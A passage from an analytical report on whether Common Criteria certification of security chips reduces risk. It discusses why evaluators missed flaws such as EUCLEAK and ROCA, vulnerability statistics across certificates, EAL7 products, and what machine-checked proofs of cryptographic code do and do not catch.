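The simplest reason is lack of time. An evaluator spends about three months attacking a new chip, and in that time has to cover power analysis, deliberately induced faults, physical probing and every function in the security target. Roche, by contrast, could spend as long as he liked on a single operation. According to Patel, searching for vulnerabilities is open-ended but an evaluation has a deadline, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

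Evaluators also work largely from known attacks. As Patel observes, they cannot rely on any step in the Common Criteria methodology to find a flaw that nobody has thought of. Before EUCLEAK, researchers had attacked a binary version of the extended Euclidean algorithm, but Roche knew of no published side-channel attack on the ordinary version. A 2020 paper noted that LibreSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, used the ordinary version as a hardened method, and that researchers considered it safe for that purpose. An evaluator checking for known attacks could have approved the inversion in good faith.

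Such a judgement lasts because evaluators reuse earlier results. Infineon's roughly 80 certificates covered only 19 chip models, and some models went through five or more evaluations. If an evaluator accepted the inversion in 2010, later evaluators who saw that the code had not changed had little reason to reassess it. The same laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, performed all the evaluations, so no competing laboratory had to assess the code independently.

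As with ROCA, confidentiality kept outsiders from correcting the mistake. When Infineon offered Roche a chip with the repaired library, he declined to test it and left that to the evaluators, because he could not confirm the repair without the source code.

Laboratory testing may also leave gaps that a certificate does not show, because the certificate records a pass either way. Patel describes, from his own work on network products, how testing becomes less thorough where a product is difficult to test. He could easily connect to a device and vary one setting at a time, but making the device start a connection itself was much harder, and he sometimes had to copy his tools onto it. Some failures could be produced only in a special build from the vendor, not the build that customers buy. In evaluations graded by EAL, the vendor also writes the test plan, and the evaluators measure its coverage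 against the vendor's own specification.

Patel's evidence on vulnerability analysis is weaker. He says this is the part of an evaluation furthest from his experience, and he worked from 2019 to 2021 in the US scheme, where the analysis typically assumes only a basic attacker. Evaluators of smartcard chips do much more than search public databases. His point about deadlines applies to them too, but his account does not show how well they use their time.

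### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

The economic explanation is less charitable. Anderson and Fuloria (2009) and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) argue that laboratories lack an incentive to look hard, because the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it. Patel summarises the result as a "market for lemons", the economists' name for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. (The Bond in question is Mike Bond, who also attacked the IBM 4758.)

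According to this argument, laboratories that search hard for flaws lose business to those that do only what the rules require. A vendor wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so it may take its next product elsewhere if a laboratory finds serious flaws and causes delay and expense. Buyers cannot reward the more thorough laboratory, because the technical report is confidential and both laboratories' certificates look the same. Nobody has to act dishonestly for this to happen. Much of the vulnerability analysis is a matter of judgement, and Patel writes that this "discretion feels commercial gravity".

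According to Patel, the harm from a shallow analysis also falls on people who didn't carry it out. The analysis rarely delays the evaluation, but the missed flaw comes to light years later, damaging the certification scheme's reputation and harming buyers, who had no say in how thorough the analysis was.

The standard example is a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal on which a shopper types a PIN. Attackers could cut a small hole in its case and hook a paperclip onto an internal communication line. According to Patel, nobody had considered such a cheap attack. A device that can be attacked this way should fail an evaluation at any level. The case is better evidence for the economic explanation than EUCLEAK is, because the difficulty of finding the flaw cannot explain why evaluators missed it.

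But the paperclip attack does not prove that money was the cause. Specialists may have concentrated on sophisticated attacks and overlooked a crude one, which could happen even in a laboratory with no commercial pressure. Infineon's use of one laboratory for 14 years is ambiguous too. A vendor might stay with a laboratory because it is lenient, or because its staff already know a complicated chip and can test it more deeply in the time available.

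### How far the laboratories can defend themselves

The laboratories' best defence is that attacks improve after an evaluation ends. BSI confirms a chip's resistance only as of the certificate's date, and it would be unfair to blame evaluators in 2010 for missing an attack that a specialist struggled to complete in 2024. This defence is strong for the early Infineon certificates.

The defence that the attack was unknown is weaker for the later evaluations. Researchers had known since about 2001 that a few bits of each nonce can be enough to recover an ECDSA key, and Minerva and TPM-Fail brought attention to variable signing times in 2019. Evaluators who examined Infineon's library after that had good reason to question any operation on the nonce whose running time varied. Roche noticed the variation in his early recordings and was surprised to find it in such a sensitive operation, although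 he did not yet know how to exploit it. Infineon could also have removed the danger without knowing of an attack, by using a longer mask or a constant-time inversion method.

Defenders also point out that a national body reviews the laboratory's work and makes the final decision. That body has its own reputation to protect and earns nothing from a vendor's sales. Its review should deter a laboratory from skipping a required test or recording a false result. It does much less to uncover an unknown flaw, because the reviewers mainly see what the laboratory chose to examine and report. BSI certified all but two of the Infineon chips Roche identified, and the Dutch body that certified the other two relied on the same laboratory.

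The 80 evaluations are also less damning than they sound, because they shared a laboratory, much of their code and probably many of their assumptions. Suppose that each had a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw. If they were independent, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be about 1 in 4,600, which would suggest that the real chance of detection was far below one in ten. But if there were really only four fresh examinations, one for each chip family, the chance that all four would miss it would be about two in three.

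This explanation shifts blame from the individual evaluators to the certification system. Repeated certification is supposed to give buyers new assurance as attacks improve. If each evaluation largely reuses the conclusions of the last, buyers can't assume that each certificate reflects a new set of tests, and an early mistake can persist for as long as the vendor keeps the code.

### Telling incentives from difficulty

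If laboratories miss flaws because vendors pay them, certification bodies should assign the laboratories or pay them from a common fund. If the flaws are simply hard to find, changing who pays would achieve little, and money would be better spent on longer evaluations or a second laboratory.

The confidential technical reports on Infineon's library would be a good place to start looking for why the flaw was missed. If the evaluators measured the inversion, discussed the 32-bit mask and gave reasons for thinking an attack would be too hard, difficulty is the better explanation. If nobody measured it, the next question is whether the evaluators ran out of time, relied on an earlier report, or had no reason to care. A record of the laboratory dropping a concern after the vendor objected would be strong evidence for the economic explanation.

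Certification bodies could learn more from the records of many evaluations than from any one file, by comparing how often each laboratory fails a product and whether vendors switch after a failure. If vendors tend to move to laboratories that find fewer flaws, and the products those laboratories evaluated later turn out to have more of them, then laboratories are gaining business by being lenient. The comparison would have to allow for differences between products, because a laboratory that specialises in well-designed chips should find fewer flaws.

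An experiment could help show whether laboratories miss flaws because of their incentives or because the flaws are hard to find. A certification body could plant known flaws in sample chips, some as cheap to exploit as the paperclip attack and others as subtle as EUCLEAK, and send the chips to several laboratories as ordinary commercial work. Vendors would choose and pay some of the laboratories, and the certification body would choose and pay the rest. All would get the same time and documents. If the laboratories chosen by vendors found fewer flaws, especially cheap ones, incentives would be the likely cause. If both groups found the cheap flaws but missed the subtle ones, the cause would be the difficulty of finding them.

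## The view that certification reduces risk despite these failures

A buyer can sensibly prefer a certified chip to an uncertified one, even though evaluators missed EUCLEAK and nobody required Infineon's primes to be unpredictable. The well-known failures prove that certified products can have serious flaws. But the fair comparison is with similar products that no laboratory has examined, and the failures don't show how many flaws those products have, or how many the certified products would have had without an evaluation.

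The public record is also biased against certification. Researchers gain more recognition for breaking a certified chip than for breaking an obscure uncertified one, so they have more reason to try. When a laboratory catches a flaw before release, it records the finding in a confidential technical report.

### Who holds the view

Certification bodies make limited claims for their certificates. The Fort Fox data diode, a device that lets data pass between two networks in one direction only, received one of the strictest certificates ever issued, at EAL7+. For the Dutch scheme, van der Schoot (2018) wrote in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* that a certificate is a statement that the product meets the requirements in its security target. He did not claim that certified products have fewer flaws than others. He told customers to consider the result in their own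 risk management and to decide for themselves when the product needs reassessment.

Vendors make stronger claims. ProvenRun, a French company whose operating system ProvenCore holds an EAL7 certificate, says the level offers "an extremely important increase in security assurance". Arbit, which makes data diodes, called unbiased validation essential for defence organisations when it announced its own EAL7+ recertification. Both companies sell certified products, so their claims are weak evidence on their own.

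Support for certification is more credible when it comes from researchers who criticise the system. Patel describes nine ways in which evaluations go wrong, but writes that the search for vulnerabilities "reliably catches inherited CVEs and cheap flaws" if the vendor honestly lists the product's components. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products refer to one another, suggests that vendors seeking a certificate may develop their products more strictly and add safeguards that uncertified counterparts lack. It also reports that some vendors responded to a flaw by narrowing the scope of the certificate instead of fixing the product and having it certified again.

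### What evaluators catch

Patel's account of laboratory work shows how an evaluation can improve a product. A vendor claims that its product supports twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator finds only nine. A device that should refuse an outdated protocol silently accepts it. Another device accepts a chain of digital identity certificates that the evaluator has deliberately broken, a fault that could let an impostor pose as a trusted server. Evaluators also restart devices and sometimes find that security settings have been lost. If a product lacks a feature that its protection profile requires, the evaluation pauses until the vendor releases new firmware.

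The buyer of an unevaluated product has to trust that the vendor made all these checks. But a laboratory's finding does not always lead to a safer product. Patel reports that when a product does less than its security target claims, the vendor amends the security target. This makes the certificate accurate without changing the product.

Patel gives no figures for how often any of this happens. His account is good evidence that evaluation removes some simple flaws, but his experience was with network products, so it is weak evidence about whether AVA_VAN.5 makes a smartcard chip harder to break.

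### What the vulnerability records show

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure the benefit across the whole Common Criteria system. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official portal and matched them to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's collection of CVE entries, which list affected products under standardised names. Their program accepted a match if the vendor and the first two parts of the version number were the same and the product's name was similar enough to the certificate's title. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them correct.

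Of the active certificates, 88 (5%) had at least one recorded vulnerability, as did 274 (7%) of the archived ones. Only 684 certificates, or 13% of the total, matched any product name in the database, so the other 87% may have no recorded vulnerabilities only because the database does not list those products. More than half of the 684 had a recorded vulnerability, but that share is too high as a general estimate because products often enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in them.

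The researchers then asked whether stricter evaluation goes with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, counting only those published while the certificate was valid. They used rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same products. It is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. If certification works as intended, the correlations should be negative.

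| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Handling of flaws after release | +0.06 | +0.14 |

A product's EAL is practically useless for predicting how many vulnerabilities it will have, since the correlation is only −0.02. The correlation for AVA_VAN, −0.08, is statistically significant, but in a sample of about 2,600 certificates even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant.

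The results for severity are more encouraging. A correlation of −0.28 or −0.34 means that, of two randomly chosen products with recorded vulnerabilities, the more strictly evaluated one would have the lower average severity roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten if the level made no difference. Janovsky and colleagues call this a "strong relationship", which seems overstated. The severity result also rests on far fewer products than the rest of the study, because a product without vulnerabilities has no average severity. The reported significance levels are consistent with a sample of about 180.

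Even this modest relationship may not be due to the evaluators. Severity is as closely related to the vendor's control of product versions as to the vulnerability analysis, and keeping good track of versions probably would not make a programming error less dangerous. More likely, careful vendors do well on both, or the kinds of products that go through strict evaluations tend to have milder flaws. For example, severity scores depend partly on whether an attacker can reach the product over a network, so a firewall tends to score worse than a device with no network connection.

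Another problem is that vulnerability counts probably depend partly on how openly vendors report flaws. In the last row of the table, products whose vendors had committed to stricter procedures for handling flaws had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, but their figures imply that this positive one would pass the same significance test in the other direction. Vendors with good procedures probably report more of their flaws.

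The study also casts some doubt on Patel's claim that evaluators reliably catch known flaws. About 41% of the matched vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. But some vendors may have patched the certified version without changing the part of the version number that the program compared. Janovsky and colleagues complain that the public documents don't show which patches a certified product includes, so outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the evaluators let through.

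### Why the study can't settle the question for chips

A much bigger limitation for the products in this report is that Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of the correlations, because they found only two distinct flaws on record for the whole category. These affected 23 certificates, 16 through ROCA and 7 through the Titan flaw. The smartcard industry does not use the CVE catalogue as its main channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so the near-absence of entries is weak evidence that the cards have few flaws.

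Leaving smartcards out of the correlations was the right decision, because nobody files CVE entries for them and including them would have made high-level products look almost flawless. But it also removed the main group of products evaluated against highly capable attackers. Chips, smartcards and related devices account for 32.8% of all certificates issued, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, and for many of those at the highest levels. Of the 1,786 entries in Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* in July 2025, 515 were at EAL5+, EAL6 or EAL6+. The correlations therefore mostly describe firewalls, printers, operating systems and similar products.

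EUCLEAK shows how misleading a chip's clean record can be. When Janovsky and colleagues published their study in 2023, Infineon's elliptic-curve library had been leaking nonces for more than a decade, but Roche had not yet found a way to exploit the leak.

The matching program also ignores the boundary of the target of evaluation, so it treats every flaw in a product as a flaw in the certified part. Most buyers would assume the same, but this is often wrong. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. The program would count a flaw in the camera's network software against the certificate, even though the evaluators had probably never tested that software.

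Even if all these errors were corrected, the study would still lack a comparison group. Every product in it is certified, so it can compare strict evaluation with lenient evaluation, but not with no evaluation. The closest it comes is comparing the kinds of weaknesses in certified products with those in an earlier study of open-source software. The most common weakness in certified products was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The eight most common weaknesses in the open-source study were all among the top fifteen for certified products. Vendors of certified products evidently make the same sorts of mistakes as everyone else, but this comparison doesn't show how many they make, and it could be far fewer.

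ROCA allows a direct comparison on one narrow point, and the result is unfavorable to certification. Infineon's certified library put the flaw into every RSA key it generated, while OpenSSL, which is ordinary free software, did not have it. But this comparison starts from a known failure, and someone could equally choose a bug in OpenSSL that no certified chip shared.

A fairer test would compare products of the same type and price, such as login keys with and without a certified chip, by giving both to the same attackers for the same number of weeks. The researchers would have to choose the products before anyone knew of flaws in them. The results still might not prove that evaluation caused the difference, since careful vendors may be more likely to apply for certificates, but buyers would learn which product to choose.

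### Whether certification makes attacks more expensive

Defenders of certification can object to counting flaws at all. AVA_VAN.5 certification is supposed to guarantee that an attack will be difficult, and an attack that requires a lot of resources may do little harm even if it works.

Defenders of certification can point to EUCLEAK. The attacker needs the owner's YubiKey and laboratory equipment, so criminals who steal millions of passwords remotely can't use it. The chip in Google's Titan key was also difficult to break. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the team that broke it considered a direct attack on such a chip "really hard" and looked for a related card that it could control more easily.

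ROCA is the obvious counterexample, because the attacker needs only the public key and not the card itself. Minerva and TPM-Fail also weaken the defence, since Minerva needed only an ordinary card reader and TPM-Fail worked over a network. The certified products did best against attackers who had to open the device and measure it, and worst where the key could be computed from information the device gave out in normal use. That pattern fits where chip evaluators put much of their effort, though five attacks are too few to prove it.

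Certification also doesn't fully explain why EUCLEAK is difficult to carry out. If a device keeps its keys inside a chip, an attacker must first steal the device, whether or not a laboratory has examined the chip. The evaluation should make it harder to extract the key after the theft. Measuring how much it helps would require knowing how long the same attackers take to extract a key from an uncertified device, so the lack of a comparison group is a problem here too.

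Whatever such a comparison showed, certification would still have one benefit, because outsiders can use the public security targets to trace a flaw to its source. Janovsky and colleagues argue that nobody could have traced Minerva to Atmel's "fast" functions without the certification documents. The same documents helped the Titan team find a card to practise on, so attackers can use them too. Buyers are probably still better off when researchers can find out which other products share a broken part.

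### The few products at EAL7

If stricter evaluation reduces risk, the benefit should be clearest at EAL7, but there are very few products to examine. The Common Criteria Portal's July 2025 count had three at EAL7 and two at EAL7+. One reason is the effort that proof requires. *Towards the formal certification of security products*, from the French research institute CEA-List, which worked with the smartcard maker Thales, reports that the necessary models and proofs can reach tens of thousands of lines.

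Thales used the institute's tools to move from EAL6 to EAL7. Its MultiApp V5.1 virtual machine, which runs applications on a smartcard, has a current EAL7 certificate from February 2026. The formal model covers the machine's basic instructions but not the loading and deletion of applications, according to the documents indexed in sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine*. The French cybersecurity agency certified ProvenCore 1.0 at EAL7 (ANSSI, 2019). The two EAL7+ products are data diodes, one from Arbit and one from the Dutch company Fox.

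The Fox diode is about as simple as a security product can be. Van der Schoot describes a box with no memory, no settings and only two subsystems, one for power and one for data. A single light source sends data through optical fibre to the receiving network, and no electrical path leads back. The evaluators considered every known type of attack, found one potential vulnerability worth testing, and could not exploit it.

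Outsiders have found flaws in the software that Fox supplies to run with the diode:

- In 2014 a researcher at the security company HelpAG found that an attacker could take control of the diode's proxy server, the computer that passes data to it, by tricking an administrator into opening a malicious file. CISA's *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), a US government advisory, warns that the attacker might stop the flow of data but could not reverse it.
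- In 2022 Ianis Bernard of NATO reported two exploitable bugs and an outdated component. One bug let an attacker crash the receiving software with a specially made packet. The other let an attacker write files where they did not belong. Fox's parent company gives the details in NCC Group's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) and says that the company had fixed everything about six weeks later.

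NCC Group says that no data could have leaked back through the diode, a vendor's claim but a believable one given the hardware. The file-writing bug was still serious, and the diode would have carried an attack that exploited it in the permitted direction. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the bug 9.8 out of 10 and says that a remote attacker could use it to run programs on the receiving computer.

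The entry also lists the diode hardware among the vulnerable products, although the bug was in the software. A program that matched certificates to vulnerabilities by name could therefore wrongly attribute a critical flaw to an EAL7+ device. The Dutch scheme certified the hardware again in September 2023 (Ton, 2023, *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*).

This is probably the best single case for the view that certification helps. The certified hardware worked as specified and limited the damage when the uncertified software around it failed. But the hardware would probably have been reliable without a certificate, because a one-way optical link with no memory has almost nothing an attacker can exploit, far less than file-transfer software. The engineers' decision to put the essential protection in such a simple part may have done more to limit the damage than the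 evaluation did, although the prospect of an EAL7 evaluation gives a vendor a good reason to make that decision.

Clean records at EAL7 would prove little. If EAL7 made no difference, and each of the five listed products had the same 7% chance of a recorded vulnerability as certified products in general, all five would still have clean records about 70% of the time. Outsiders also have few opportunities to look for vulnerabilities. Anyone can buy a YubiKey and spend two years studying it, as Roche did, but data diodes go mainly to military and industrial customers, and an academic who took one apart would be unlikely to extract a key or produce a substantial paper.

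## Whether machine-checked proof would have prevented the flaws

A laboratory can test only a sample of what a chip does, while a mathematical proof can cover every input, so proof seems the natural remedy for flaws that years of testing missed. Software is formally verified if someone has proved, with a computer checking each step, that it meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Beckert, Bruns and Grebing argued in *Mind the Gap* (2010) that certification must include such proofs of program code to deliver reliably secure software.

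EAL7 requires the vendor to formally verify only the upper part of the product's design, although its official name, "formally verified design and tested", might suggest more.

### What EAL6 and EAL7 require

At these levels the vendor describes the product several times, in increasing detail. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria sets the form of each description.

| Description | EAL6 | EAL7 |
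|---|---|---|
| Security policy, such as who may read which data | Formal | Formal |
| What each security function does | Semi-formal | Semi-formal and formal |
| High-level design | Semi-formal | Semi-formal and formal |
| Individual modules | Semi-formal | Semi-formal |
| Source code | The vendor matches it to the design | The same, with tests that go down to the code |

At EAL7 the vendor must also prove that the formal descriptions agree with one another, but the proofs only go down to the high-level design. Below that level, evaluators read the code, follow the vendor's mapping from the design to the code, and run tests.

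Beckert and colleagues found the same gap in version 3.1 of the standard, which did not require proof that the code met the specification. They cite critics who called the process "testing the paperwork". They also point out that the standard did not explain how the source code relates to the finished product.

The Mondex electronic purse, a smartcard that stored money, was certified at level E6 of an older European scheme, which is comparable to EAL7. Its specification was in a mathematical language and its proofs were on paper, but neither covered the source code. Schmitt and Tonin later wrote their own version of the program and proved that it worked correctly. Their work showed that code-level proof was feasible for a product of this size, but it did not verify the code on the cards people used.

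The 2022 edition appears stricter in one respect. In *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for CC:2022 transition*, the Joint Interpretation Library (2024), which publishes guidance for European certification bodies, reads it as requiring a formal model of all the product's security functions. Complete models of complicated products have taken a great deal of effort, so the guidance allows partial models for now. A smartcard chip's model must cover at least the memory management and the function that loads new code, if the chip has them. For a Java Card platform, which runs applications on a card, the model must cover at least the firewall between applications. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025) adopts this approach for the European Union's scheme.

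These two kinds of product account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates from the last twenty years. A chip can therefore reach EAL6 without a formal model of how it generates RSA keys or computes signatures, the two functions that failed in Infineon's chips.

### What somebody would have had to prove

If the vendors had gone beyond the standard and proved properties of their code, that might have helped, depending on which properties they chose.

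| Flaw | Property to prove | Can present tools prove it? | What somebody had to think of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | The primes have nearly as much entropy as primes chosen at random | Yes, assuming the hardware supplies random bits | That a prime search can lose entropy |
| EUCLEAK | Running time does not depend on the nonce, even after masking | Yes, under a model of the processor's timing | That a masked nonce may still be secret |
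| Minerva, TPM-Fail | Running time does not depend on the nonce | Yes, under the same kind of model | Nothing new, since timing attacks date from the 1990s |
| Titan key | Electromagnetic emissions do not depend on the nonce | Only under a simplified model of what the chip emits | Which operations leak |
| IBM 4758 | No sequence of commands reveals a key to an attacker with realistic computing power | Partly | That an officer may alter a key, and that an attacker may search for thousands of related keys at once |
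| X9.31 generator | Nobody with a copy of the software can learn the generator's key | Yes, given a trustworthy source for the key | Nothing new, since cryptographers knew the danger by 1998 |
| Taiwan's cards | The card tests and processes random bits before using them | Yes for the software, no for the physical source | Nothing new, since standards required it |

The answers about tools are judgements, because most of the products' code is secret and outsiders can't attempt the proofs.

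Whether a machine-checked proof would have prevented ROCA depends on the property proved. Infineon could have proved that every key had the correct form, and the keys would still have been just as weak.

An engineer would check that the primes were unpredictable enough by counting how many the library can produce. That number can't exceed the number of possible pairs of k and a. Proof software can handle such counting arguments, but only if someone requests one.

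Checking code for secret-dependent timing, the flaw behind EUCLEAK, was already routine. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes an automatic check that his company, Cryspen, applies to its cryptographic software. It rejects any program that divides a secret number, compares it, branches on it or uses it as a position in a table, because the time these operations take can depend on the secret. The check would have rejected Infineon's inversion, which divides repeatedly, unless a programmer had labelled the masked nonce as public.

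That label would have been tempting, since a mask is meant to make a number safe to reveal. The proof would then have assumed that a 32-bit mask hides the nonce, which is false. But the assumption would have been written down, so an evaluator could have questioned it.

Checks of this kind have found real flaws. While verifying their own code for Kyber, a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers, Bhargavan's team found a division whose running time depended on a secret. Other widely used implementations of Kyber had the same flaw, now known as KyberSlash. But Bhargavan's slides also list what the check misses, including leaks that a compiler introduces when it translates the source code and leaks that originate in the processor. The software in Google's Titan key took the same time for every nonce, so it could have passed a timing check even though the chip's emissions revealed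 the secret key.

The IBM 4758 is the hardest of these cases, because a proof about it needs a realistic model of the attacker. Many proofs about security protocols assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Such a proof could easily miss Clayton and Bond's attack, which finds DES keys by trying possible keys. A model that counts the attacker's computing steps would be more suitable, but it would also have to include a dishonest officer who alters a key while entering it. A simpler proof that the banking software matched its specification would not have been enough, because the main weaknesses were in the specification.

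Machine-checked proof would most likely have prevented EUCLEAK, because the operation that leaked would have failed a standard check. It would have prevented ROCA only if someone had first written the missing requirement.

### The dispute over libcrux and hpke-rs

Software with proofs has failed too. The most detailed recent case concerns two of Cryspen's open-source libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, which the messaging app Signal has used. Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software (2026), a firm that audits cryptographic code.

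Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software disputes this claim. His *Verification Theatre* (2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. He sorts them by the verification boundary, the line between code covered by machine-checked proofs and code trusted without them. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. A post on the firm's blog, *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (2026), adds three more projects and brings the total to sixteen bugs. (Current versions of Kobeissi's texts call Cryspen "CE Labs".)

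#### A flaw outside the boundary

One of the nine was in how hpke-rs numbers messages. The library encrypts a series of messages under one key and uses a counter to give each a different nonce. These nonces need not be secret, unlike those in ECDSA, but they must never repeat. The counter had 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated. With AES-GCM, a common encryption method, a repeated nonce can let an attacker forge messages.

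OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. That seems high for most uses, since a program sending a thousand messages a second would need about 50 days in a single session to reach the limit. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.0 as affected and 0.6.0 as repaired. A proof that nonces never repeat would have failed on this code, so the case supports verifying more of the library.

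Another of the nine, a bug in libcrux's code for certain processors, did affect users by causing decryption failures in the part of Signal that updates a conversation's keys. A third is weak evidence against the verified library because, according to OSV's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026), it did not affect programs that used hpke-rs with libcrux. hpke-rs implements the HPKE standard, which requires programs to reject an all-zero shared secret, but it omitted the check when it ran with a different cryptographic library.

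#### A flaw inside the boundary

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) examines three of the other four in detail. One is an error in the specification for ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits, and later expands each one by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program usually rounds a division by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder, so here it should add 2^(d−1).

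Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, apparently copied from the opposite operation, which divides by 3329 and for which 1664 is correct. If d is 1, expanding the number 1 should give (3329 + 1)/2 = 1665. The specification gives (3329 + 1664)/2, which rounds down to 2496. Symbolic Software's claim that the results are wrong for every input is slightly overstated, since zero expands to zero with either constant when d is 11. But the error was large enough that any real comparison with the program would have revealed it.

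The program itself added the right number, so it did not match its incorrect specification. A proof checker would have rejected the program, but Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept that module without checking it. Cryspen's public status document nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

The other errors of this kind were similar:

- A supporting statement in a proof claimed that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned them on.
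- The specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a mathematical transformation that the program performed correctly.
- In ML-DSA, a signature method, the specification of a multiplication was wrong. Other proofs relied on it as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof.

#### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan (2026) answered the first set of findings on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He is Cryspen's chief research scientist and wrote the ML-KEM specification. He said that verified software can still have bugs, that Cryspen had not yet verified all of libcrux, and that the library was an early release. He took personal responsibility for the processor bug, which was in unverified code, and wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded the same day with the three ML-KEM errors.

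Whether those errors refute him depends on what counts as verified code. One can argue that verification did not fail, since none of the three made the program compute a wrong answer and the proofs that would have exposed them had never been run. But that argument is a poor defence of the status document, which a customer would have relied on. It also fits badly with Bhargavan's statement that Cryspen fully verifies every change to the code before accepting it. If Symbolic Software describes the build settings correctly, that statement was untrue of the slow modules.

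Bhargavan's better evidence is the record of HACL*, an older library that he helped to develop with Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Firefox and Linux use code from it. Its developers verified 245,000 lines in the language F*, from which their tools generated 135,000 lines of ordinary code. He reports that in nine years of use they twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C code, about 1,800 lines or a little over 1% of the total, that connects the library to particular platforms.

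This is a good record, and reviewers from Firefox and Linux had opportunities to contradict it. But the source is one of the project's leaders, who gives no total for the bugs in the connecting code.

#### Commercial interests

Both companies have money at stake. Cryspen sells high-assurance software and services, so it benefits if customers think of its products as proved. Symbolic Software sells audits, which are easier to sell to customers who think that proofs are not enough, and its February post ended with an invitation to hire the firm. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed repairs and then adopted them. GitLab's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026) reproduces an advisory that Cryspen published on 13 February, eight days after the first public criticism.

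Readers can check the technical findings, since the code is public and the arithmetic is short. The accusation of "theatre" is harder to assess because it implies something about intentions. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but judged that Amazon managed them better in some respects. He recommends running the proofs automatically and documenting what they cover, which suggests that the problem is as much about discipline as mathematics.

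### Older failures of verified software

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a processor's instructions, and its developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the source code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs in the compilers tested, found by translating randomly generated programs with several compilers and comparing the results. The wrong translations found in CompCert came from parts without proofs. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no bugs in its verified optimising stages, although the corresponding stages of the other compilers had bugs.

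The tests also showed that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that did not exist on the real processor, though the next program in the chain rejected them. In 2012 Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy published a verified parser, the part of a compiler that reads the source text, and CompCert adopted it. This extended verification to more of the front end, where Yang's team had found errors.

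*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three research systems that coordinate several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the systems to networks and disks, three in specifications and two in verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing program for these weak points, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

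About 70% of the bugs, both here and in Kobeissi's list, were in unverified code. The two figures may agree partly by coincidence, and reviewers may search hardest where they expect to find something. But three separate projects (CompCert, HACL* and these distributed systems) each have a verified core with no known errors, which is hard to explain unless proof removes bugs.

### What proof removes and what it moves

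Proof is most useful against mistakes in implementing a precise design, such as a miscalculation that happens only for rare inputs. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports an example from Apple's verification of its own ML-KEM and ML-DSA code. An early version of the ML-DSA code lacked a step, so a number could occasionally leave its expected range and produce wrong output. Apple fixed the error before release and says ordinary testing would probably have missed it. This is a vendor's account, but Apple published the proofs and tools so that outsiders can repeat the work.

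If the design is wrong or the specification is incomplete, a proof only confirms that the program has the same fault. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) opens with a case close to ROCA, in which a change that the Linux distributor Debian made to OpenSSL left its keys guessable. The paper presents formal verification as a way to rule out such errors relative to a specification, but a specification that described only the form of a finished key would have allowed both Debian's mistake and Infineon's.

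Proof greatly shortens the text that people have to judge. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI programs to prove security properties of Signal's main library. A small, separate program checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the behaviour of the processor. That is a 250th of the length of the proofs but still a lot to read, and an omission in those lines could mean that the theorem doesn't rule out a real attack.

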